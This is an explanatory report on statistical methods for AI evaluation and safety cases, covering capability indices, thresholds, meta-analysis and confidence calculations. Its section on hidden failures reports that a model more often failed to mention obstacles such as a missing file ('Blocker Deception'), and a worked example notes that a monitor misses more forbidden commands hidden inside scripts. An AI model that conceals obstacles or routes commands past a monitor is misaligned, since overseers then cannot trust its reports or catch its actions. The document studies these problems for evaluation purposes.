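Latent-ability models treat scores as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Most use item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. For a single question, or item, the standard formula is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. If *a* is 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance.

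Software fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the results together. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would give the same predictions.

Batzner and colleagues fitted one ability scale to individual items from several datasets in their collection. The items in Wordle Arena, a word-game test, were generally harder than those in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and varied more in difficulty. They expect GPQA Diamond to go quickly from hard to saturated, meaning that most models do too well for the test to separate them. They expect Wordle Arena to stay useful for longer.

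Two tests don't need any items in common if some models took both. Suppose every slope is 1 and test X has difficulty 0.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | Not tested | 73% | 3 |

1. The scores on X give P an ability of 1 and Q an ability of 2.
2. Q scored 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty must equal Q's ability, which is 2.
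3. R scored 73% on Y, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 3.

R is therefore two units ahead of P, although they never took the same test. The comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q had trained on Y's questions and scored 73% there, we would estimate Y's difficulty as 1 and R's ability as 2, one unit lower than before, even though R had not changed. Real tests also have different slopes, so at least two models of different ability have to take both tests, and many more are needed to limit the influence of any one model.

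### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach to put general AI capability on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind its index. They apply the same S-shaped curve to a model's score on a whole benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)))

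*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>*b*</sub> is its slope. After removing models tested on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's, at high reasoning effort, was 2.65.

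The fitted curves accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also checked capability against time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A line fitted to about 60% of the models accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the rest. An increase of one unit in capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

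Because the method uses whole-benchmark scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index may miss other kinds of useful work.

The index, the ECI, now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and uses a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty in each value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130, and GPT-5 at medium effort has a value of 150. A model with a given index value can have widely different success rates on different tests. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, which has an index value of 142, scored 78% on a practice mathematics competition and 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

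AI developers have adapted the index too. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes an internal Anthropic version that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so this version's values aren't comparable with Epoch's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of those models' system card, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index".

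The index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability. This also affects claims that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth in the best models' capability nearly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they simulated steady progress, their procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time, and they recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

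### Is there really one ability?

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

These correlations probably overstate how well one number separates the leading models. New, large models beat old, small ones at almost everything, which raises any correlation calculated across both groups. A buyer choosing among the latest models needs to know whether they rank in the same order from test to test, and those models share much of the improvement that raises the correlations.

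Ho and colleagues found patterns in the errors that a single ability can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI in which two factors explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

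Someone building an index can test the assumption that one ability underlies all the scores by hiding some scores, predicting them from the rest and checking whether the errors cluster by developer or subject. If they do, the index needs to account for a second ability or score the subjects separately. Evidence from capability benchmarks offers little support for making the same assumption about safety tests, where there is less reason to expect a single underlying quality. For example, an agent that resists instructions planted in the text it reads could still hide its own mistakes.

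### When good scores hide a failure

Item response theory weights items by how well they separate models, not by how much damage a wrong answer would do. If every item has the same slope, the estimated ability depends only on how many items the model got right. An agent that failed only an item about deleting a customer database would then get the same estimate as one that failed only an item about formatting a date. Letting the slopes differ doesn't fix this, because an item that nearly all models pass may have a shallow slope and count for very little.

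For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page headed "Blocker Deception".

Suppose someone averaged ten such tests with equal weights. If the workplace score rose by six points, the two obstacle scores fell by three points each, and the other seven scores stayed level, the average would not move. A reader would conclude that nothing had changed, although users could rely less on the model's account of its work. If the company's engineers check jobs by reading the agent's own reports, the two obstacle tests matter more to the company's safety case than the seven that stayed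 level.

OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A company that connects the model to its own software would need to add similar instructions and repeat the tests.

Mowshowitz argues that even the level scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

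### Averages and separate thresholds

Under an averaging rule, a system passes if Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *T*, where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its score on test *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that test's weight. A large enough gain on one test can make up for a loss on another, if the score has room to rise that far. With separate thresholds, a system must have *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>*i*</sub> on every test, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a failure. Separate thresholds also don't need a common scale, but the weakest-link rule does, because finding the lowest grade means comparing grades across tests.

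OpenAI uses separate thresholds for different dangerous capabilities. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Sol meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, but does not reach High for AI self-improvement. Averaging those levels would suggest that the model is High overall and hide that cybersecurity calls for the strictest safeguards.

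When there are many thresholds, an acceptable system is likely to miss at least one by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Rerunning failed tests until they pass would let unacceptable systems through, so testers should make each test large enough that acceptable systems rarely fail, or set the rules for repeating a test in advance. Thresholds also can't rank two systems that both pass. A company could use thresholds to decide which systems are acceptable and then use an average to choose among those.

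One result can legitimately offset another when both count the same harm in the same unit. The company's claim allows damage in one job in 10,000, whatever the cause. If misunderstood instructions cause damage in 0.3 jobs per 10,000 and planted text causes it in 0.5, the total is at most 0.8, and a decrease in one can make up for an increase in the other. A separate limit of one in 10,000 for each cause would be a mistake, because the two together could damage two jobs in 10,000.

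| Claim | Suitable method | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A is generally more capable than B | Latent-ability model, or an average with fixed reference points | The tests cover the relevant abilities; one ability explains most differences, or the weights are defensible |
| A beats B on most tests | Majority comparison | The tests deserve equal votes |
| The system stays within its limit for every listed harm | Separate thresholds | The list is complete, and each test is strong enough to show that its limit holds |
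| The total rate of one harm is below a limit | Adding the rates for each cause | Every rate counts the same harm per job, and no cause is missing |

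## Pooling estimates and handling results that conflict

Suppose four teams test the company's monitor, and each plants 200 forbidden commands. The monitor misses 4%, 6%, 26% and 28% of the commands in the four tests. If all four teams are estimating the same miss rate, combining their results should give a more precise figure than any one team's result. Meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, can do this and can also show when the results differ too much for a single figure to be useful.

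### Fixed and random effects

The simplest method, the fixed-effect model, assumes that there is one true miss rate and that the teams' results differ only through sampling error. Each result *y* gets a weight *w* equal to 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error, so precise results count for more:

pooled estimate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*, with standard error 1/√Σ*w*

| Team | Missed | Standard error in points | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
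|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1.4 | 48% | 26% |
| B | 6% | 1.7 | 33% | 26% |
| C | 26% | 3.1 | 10% | 24% |
| D | 28% | 3.2 | 9% | 24% |

The pooled miss rate is 9.0%, with a 95% interval from 7.1% to 10.9%. None of the four results falls inside that interval.

Two statistics help detect the problem. *Q* is the sum of *w*(*y* − pooled estimate)² over all the tests. If the results of *k* tests differed only because of sampling error, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. Here *k* − 1 is 3, but *Q* is 82. *I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q* estimates the share of the variation that sampling error doesn't explain, which is 96% here.

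A random-effects model allows the true rate to differ from test to test, with variance τ². It changes each weight to 1/(*s*² + τ²), which makes the weights more equal. The most common estimate of τ², which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, is:

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*)

For the monitor, τ is 10.7 points and the pooled rate rises to 15.7%. This rate estimates the average over many tests like these four, but it still doesn't describe any one of them.

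The teams' results differ because A and B sent their commands directly, while C and D hid theirs inside scripts. The monitor misses about 5% of direct commands and 27% of those inside scripts. In the pilot, the agent sent 40% of its commands directly and 60% inside scripts, so the company should expect a miss rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 27% = 18.2%. Neither model could have produced this figure, because neither included any information about how the agent sends its commands.

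The fixed-effect estimate of the miss rate was also too low because the two lowest rates got 81% of the weight, even though all four teams planted the same number of commands. A proportion near zero has a smaller standard error, so it gets more weight. Models that work with the counts directly avoid this problem.

*I*² depends on the number of trials as well as the size of the disagreement, which makes it easy to misread. If two tests find failure rates of 1% and 2%, *I*² is zero with 200 trials per test and 97% with 10,000. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, and whether that matters depends on the claim.

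### Too few tests to measure the variation

AI testers rarely have more than a handful of comparable results, which is too few to estimate a variance reliably. Even if four tests had no sampling error and their true rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ, the standard deviation of those rates, would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

The estimate can also be zero when the true rates do vary, because the formula gives a negative number whenever *Q* is below *k* − 1, and analysts then replace it with zero. If the true rates vary as much as the sampling error does, this happens to about 32% of sets of four equally precise tests. The random-effects model then gives the same narrow interval as the fixed-effect model.

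The Hartung–Knapp method allows for some of this uncertainty and widens the monitor's interval from 4.9–26.4% to 0–36%. A prediction interval, which is a range for the true rate in a fifth test, would run from 0 to 67%. With so few tests, showing all the results and looking for the cause of the differences is usually more informative.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies and found an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1% for the AI models. The models did not differ significantly from physicians overall, but did worse than expert physicians. Since the studies covered many models and medical specialties, a hospital shouldn't expect 52.1% accuracy from the particular model it wants to buy.

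The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies related ideas within a single test in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). It distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. To estimate the second, it uses generalised linear mixed models, which model each answer as right or wrong and treat the questions' difficulty as random variation. The choice between the two kinds of accuracy depends on what the tester wants to claim, and it resembles the choice between fixed and random effects.

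### Different metrics, one hypothesis

A meta-analysis requires estimates of the same quantity. Tests with different metrics can still be combined if they all bear on the same hypothesis, such as "the agent strays on at least 1% of ordinary jobs." The three common methods each combine a different summary of the evidence.

| Method | How to combine | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | Multiply them | The results are independent under each hypothesis |
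| *P*-values, by Fisher's method | Add their logarithms | The results are independent if the hypothesis is true |
| E-values | Multiply them | As for *p*-values, or each is valid given the earlier results |
| E-values | Average them | None about dependence |

In the earlier example, an unsafe system passed a test 20% of the time and an acceptable one 80% of the time, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Multiplying the ratios for passes on two such tests gives 1/16. But if the tests share a judge, an unsafe system that has passed the first might pass the second 60% of the time, and an acceptable one 90% of the time. The second pass then has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and the pair has a ratio of 1/6. Calculating each ratio given the earlier results is always valid, but testers seldom have the data to do it.

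A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated hypothesis, the null, is true. For a safety claim, the null should be that the system is *not* safe enough, so that a small *p*-value supports safety. Fisher's method calculates:

*T* = −2 Σ ln *p*

If the null is true and the *k* tests are independent, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Three *p*-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 give *T* = 15.3 and a combined *p*-value of 0.018, so three individually inconclusive results can be fairly convincing together. If the tests may be dependent, multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests is still valid, but here it gives a combined *p*-value of 0.18.

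Fisher's method can mislead when the tests concern different hypotheses. Suppose the company tests whether three separate hazards are each below their limits and gets *p*-values of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The method combines them into 0.027, which is evidence only that *at least one* hazard is below its limit. To claim that all three are, the company has to use the largest *p*-value, which is 0.9.

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages no more than 1 if the null is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence that the null is false. If the null is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. For instance, if an agent never strays in 300 trials, the e-value against the null that it strays at least 1% of the time is 1/0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20.

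Vovk and Wang (2021), in *E-values: Calibration, combination and applications*, study how to combine e-values. Averaging is valid however the results are related, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. But an average can't exceed its largest member, so results that agree don't combine into stronger evidence than the strongest one alone. For example, e-values of 20, 10 and 0.5 multiply to 100 but average 10.2. A company that can't show that its tests are independent can still use the average, provided it doesn't choose the weights after seeing the results.

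### Finding out why results conflict

When two results disagree, looking for the cause is more useful than averaging them or keeping the one from the better-known tester. The first step is to check whether the figures are comparable, before drawing any conclusions from them.

1. **Different estimands.** One test may count single attempts and the other the best of 20. If so, the results may not conflict at all.
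2. **Judge error.** If the gap closes when one judge rescores both sets of outputs, use the rescored results.
3. **Different conditions.** Compare the versions, tools, safeguards and kinds of job, then repeat one test under the other's conditions. If that removes the gap, both results stand, and the claim should rest on the one that resembles real use.
4. **Chance.** Calculate how often sampling error alone would produce a gap this large. If the answer is "quite often", pool the results.
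5. **Real variation.** If a gap remains, the system's behaviour varies in a way that nobody has explained. Report the range, narrow the claim or plan for the worst result until someone finds the cause.

Suppose the monitor misses 20 of the company's 200 planted commands (10%) and 16 of an outside tester's 100 (16%). If the first three checks turn up nothing, the difference is unremarkable, since chance would produce one at least as large about 15% of the time. Pooling the results gives 36 misses in 300, or 12%. The checks should come first because two tests that define a miss differently can also differ by six points, and pooling their results would give a rate with no clear meaning.

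### Whether different kinds of evidence can be combined at all

Every method has biases, and repeating a test makes its estimate more precise without removing them. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) recommends addressing one causal question with several methods whose main biases are unrelated, and stating in advance which way each bias is likely to push the result. Agreement between the methods is especially convincing when their biases push in opposite directions.

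In Britain, for example, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, so family income might explain a link between breastfeeding and healthier children. Brion, Lawlor and colleagues (2011) compared British children with children in Pelotas, Brazil, where breastfeeding had little connection with income. The link with lower body mass index appeared only in Britain, which suggests that income or something related to it was responsible. The link with higher IQ appeared in both places, so it is harder to attribute to income.

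The company could triangulate using its log checker and the program that compares files before and after each trial. The checker tends to miss damage, while the file comparison tends to report too much because it also picks up changes made by other people's software. If the checker finds one damaging trial in 500 and the comparison finds four, the true count is probably between one and four. Two log checkers that both found one would be less useful, because both would tend to miss damage.

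The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that such agreement is common enough to rely on. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), he argues that different kinds of evidence are often discordant. They may be inconsistent, with one method favouring a hypothesis and another counting against it, or incongruent, with results in such different terms that it is unclear whether they agree. His example is the spread of influenza, where different kinds of study supported different routes of transmission. Someone then has to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and triangulation provides no rule for this.

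Stegenga's *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (2013) argues that no rule for combining different kinds of evidence is fully satisfactory. It treats each kind of evidence as a ranking of hypotheses by how well that evidence supports them, then applies Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

Aki Lehtinen replied in *On the impossibility of amalgamating evidence* (2013) that combining evidence differs in relevant ways from combining votes, and that Arrow's theorem draws attention to the wrong issues. A likelihood ratio, for example, shows how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another, while a ranking gives only their order. A ratio of ten also means the same thing for a red-team test as for a code inspection. When the results are independent, multiplying their likelihoods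 satisfies the natural counterparts of Arrow's conditions.

That reply seems right about the theorem, but it leaves Stegenga's earlier objection mostly unanswered. Someone still has to supply the likelihoods, and two competent assessors may give very different ones for an interview or an expert's opinion. No formula would make them agree, but they can at least find out which likelihood they disagree about and what evidence would settle it.

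### A dispute over the pace of AI research

Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR disagreed in 2026 about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning of much faster acceleration. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not reached that threshold, although SiliconANGLE notes that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

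Part of Anthropic's evidence was the trend in its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also describes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The reported score was 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The CoBench score is evidence about a different hypothesis, since AI could double the pace of research long before it could replace the researchers.

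METR had made a similar objection to Anthropic's previous report, from February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models were already doing too well on most of the relevant tests. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and that the evidence was not enough to establish the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since.

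METR had much better access for the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training data and interviewed researchers, but did not try the unreleased models itself. METR also read a private version of the report. The public version said that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

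METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Several figures from METR's work have since circulated as "the speed-up", but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
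|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model, in informal polls |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration that METR calculated from one indicator in the private report |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks, as of October 2026 |

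The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

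Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads the policy. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the policy less strictly. She takes it to require that overall progress be twice as fast as before (or that Anthropic expect it to be) and that AI be a plausible cause. On that reading, she concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

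Outsiders can't settle the matter with the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. It adds that a single jump in capability could explain the scores of public models alone, but that the scores of internal models make this explanation much harder to believe.

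In the week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. In its amended S-1 filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on its observations of current ones. Neither statement independently confirms METR's estimate, since both organisations worked from Anthropic's data. Anyone who cites the estimate in a safety case should record the redacted evidence as an open defeater and count METR's and Anthropic's analyses of the index as one line of evidence.

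## Calculating confidence in an argument with probability rules

After weighing each result, the company still has to decide how confident it is in the whole claim. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. Confidence is different from the failure rate stated in the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. An assessor who is 95% confident that the agent does damage in at most one job in 10,000 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. That 5% is the assessor's doubt about the claim, not the share of jobs that go wrong.

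Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence from the bottom of the evidence graph upwards. Assessors give figures for the lowest claims, and a rule at each step turns these into a figure for the claim above. They use the rules only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and have resolved its defeaters or accepted them as minor, so nobody can use a high figure to excuse a known serious flaw.

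### The earlier rules

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, relied on two rules, whatever the reason for splitting a claim. With *c* for confidence and *d* for doubt, they are:

- Product of confidences: parent confidence = *c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *c*<sub>*n*</sub>
- Sum of doubts: parent confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>), or zero if that is negative

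Both rules treat the parent claim as true only if every sub-claim is true. Multiplying the sub-claims' probabilities gives the exact probability of the parent claim if the sub-claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower limit however the sub-claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false.

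Confidence falls quickly under either rule as sub-claims are added. If an argument needs 100 sub-claims, each with 99% confidence, its overall confidence is 37% when the confidences are multiplied and zero when the doubts are summed. Adding a second line of evidence for the same claim also lowers the result, though it should raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these rules for general use, because the resulting confidence in the main claim is always very low and hardly reflects how the argument works.

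### A rule for each kind of step

Their newer method starts from concerns, possible situations in which the parent claim is false. Evidence eliminates some of these concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the share eliminated, weighted by how likely each concern is. The right rule for combining confidence in the sub-claims depends on how the concerns they eliminate overlap.

When a claim rests on one sub-claim, assessors calculate their confidence in the claim by multiplying their confidence in the sub-claim, the inference and the side-claim. If they are 80% confident that tests reached a certain level of code coverage, 95% confident in the inference from coverage to "no unreachable code", and 90% confident in the side-claim, their confidence that there is no unreachable code is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 68.4%.

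When separate lines of evidence support the same claim, and each one's chance of missing a concern is independent of the others', the remaining doubt is the product of their individual doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Independence is itself a side-claim, and multiplying by 90% confidence in it lowers the result to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but here the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because multiplying treats a false side-claim as leaving no support at all. If the two methods overlap completely, the assessors still have the testing. Giving that possibility a 10% weight produces 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%, provided that the overlap is no reason to distrust the tests.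 Multiplying does suit a side-claim whose failure removes all the support, such as the claim that engineers measured coverage on the executable code.

**Partitions.** When each sub-claim covers a separate part of the concerns, such as one hazard, the combined confidence is a weighted sum of the confidence in each part. Suppose 60% of the concern is about one hazard, 30% about another and 10% about everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The sum is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%. The side-claim is that the parts are complete and don't overlap. With 99% confidence in it, the result is 0.99 × 90.5% = 89.6%.

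If testing has already ruled out every concern that static analysis could, the analysis adds nothing and confidence stays at the higher of the two figures, 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for taking the higher figure, except as a cautious substitute when nobody can justify treating the two kinds of evidence as independent.

In an argument with **cumulative steps**, each sub-claim builds on the one before, and all must hold. Multiplying the confidences in the sub-claims gives the correct overall confidence if assessors estimate each one assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If they can't, one minus the sum of the doubts about each sub-claim is still a lower limit on the overall confidence.

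### When nobody knows how the evidence overlaps

The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the lowest and highest probabilities that are possible when two probabilities are known but their dependence isn't:

- At least one of two statements is true: from max(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>) to min(1, *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)
- Both are true: from max(0, *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − 1) to min(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>)

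The "at least one" bounds apply to diverse evidence, where a concern remains only if both lines of evidence miss it. The "both" bounds apply when the parent claim requires both sub-claims to be true.

| Confidence in each | Diverse evidence: range | If independent | Both needed: range | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 49% | 49% to 98% | 74% | 0% to 49% | 24% |
| 95% and 90% | 95% to 100% | 99.5% | 85% to 90% | 85.5% |

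If two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence, their combined confidence can be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones. Assuming independence gives one value within that range. The range is much narrower in the second row, but it still matters for a dangerous system, because the remaining doubt could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

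### The same figures under every rule

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all their rules to three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Why the three sub-claims are there | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold; dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold; independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All must hold, in sequence; 89% for the second step given the first, 95% for the third given both | Conditional product | 76.1% |
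| Separate parts of equal importance | Mean | 85% |
| Separate parts weighted 50, 30 and 20 | Weighted sum | 86.5% |
| Same claim; the strongest line covers the others | Maximum | 90% |
| Same claim; independent lines | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

Doubt in the parent claim is 150 times as large in the first row as in the last. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the results could justify almost any decision, so before anyone assigns a figure, the company should record in its evidence graph why each claim has the sub-claims it does.

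The company's own argument doesn't fit any single row. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its agent rarely strays, 85% confident in the monitor's catch rate and 80% confident that the sandbox would contain the agent. The monitor misses about 18% of forbidden commands, so it can keep damage within the limit only if the agent also rarely strays. If those two together would be enough, and the sandbox alone would also be enough, the claim fails only when both the pair and the sandbox fail. With independence throughout, confidence is 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.85) × (1 − 0.80) = 95.3%. Treating the three as independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own, would give 99.7% and understate the doubt by a factor of almost 16.

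### A trial on a frontier AI argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the two earlier rules to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part is the seven-day shutdown argument described earlier, whose three steps are detecting a novel attack, updating the safety case and taking the system offline.

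The example uses seven illustrative confidence figures. The evidence for the three steps got 60%, 90% and 80%, and the side-claims about that evidence got 80%, 90% and 70%. The side-claim that the steps would follow each other without delay got 80%. Multiplying all seven gives 17%. The shortfalls from 100%, or doubts, add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero confidence. To reach 95% overall under either rule, each figure would have to be about 99.3%. The example covers only a small fragment of a much larger safety case.

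Barrett and colleagues suggest that assuming independence may contribute to such low results. That can't explain the zero, because the sum of doubts doesn't assume independence, although they say it does. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the three steps, leaving out the side-claim about delay. The steps are cumulative, and their wording makes each one conditional on the one before, so the product of 21.8% is exact for these inputs. The newer method therefore doesn't raise confidence in this argument. Confidence is low because the inputs are low, and only better evidence or a different design could raise it.

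The calculation was more useful for comparing two defeaters: that past attacks had gone undetected for weeks, and that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol. Given the improvements that Barrett and colleagues assumed, refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. They also proposed a priority score, which adds this gain to the probability that the defeater is correct and divides the sum by the effort of investigating it. With equal weights, the gains of 0.08 and 0.03 have little effect on the score compared with the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, so a team that wants the confidence calculation to influence its priorities would have to change the weights.

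### Asking language models for the figures

Someone has to assign probabilities to the argument's lowest-level claims. Some probabilities follow almost directly from a record, but others require a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. The traditional way to collect such judgements is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasons and then revise their estimates.

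Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each with one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers stayed consistent between rounds counted more toward the final figure.

They checked the panel on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel's probabilities were closer than the site's own forecasts to how often events happened. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters to the cyber argument was to be correct. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the results varied little when they repeated the procedure.

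The check on Metaculus questions supports using the panel for general forecasting, but it doesn't validate the estimates for the defeaters, because nobody has the right answers to compare them with. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, since copies of one model can share the same mistake. The seven figures in the shutdown calculation didn't come from the panel, so nobody tested the whole procedure, from eliciting figures to calculating a final confidence. Barrett and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from models.

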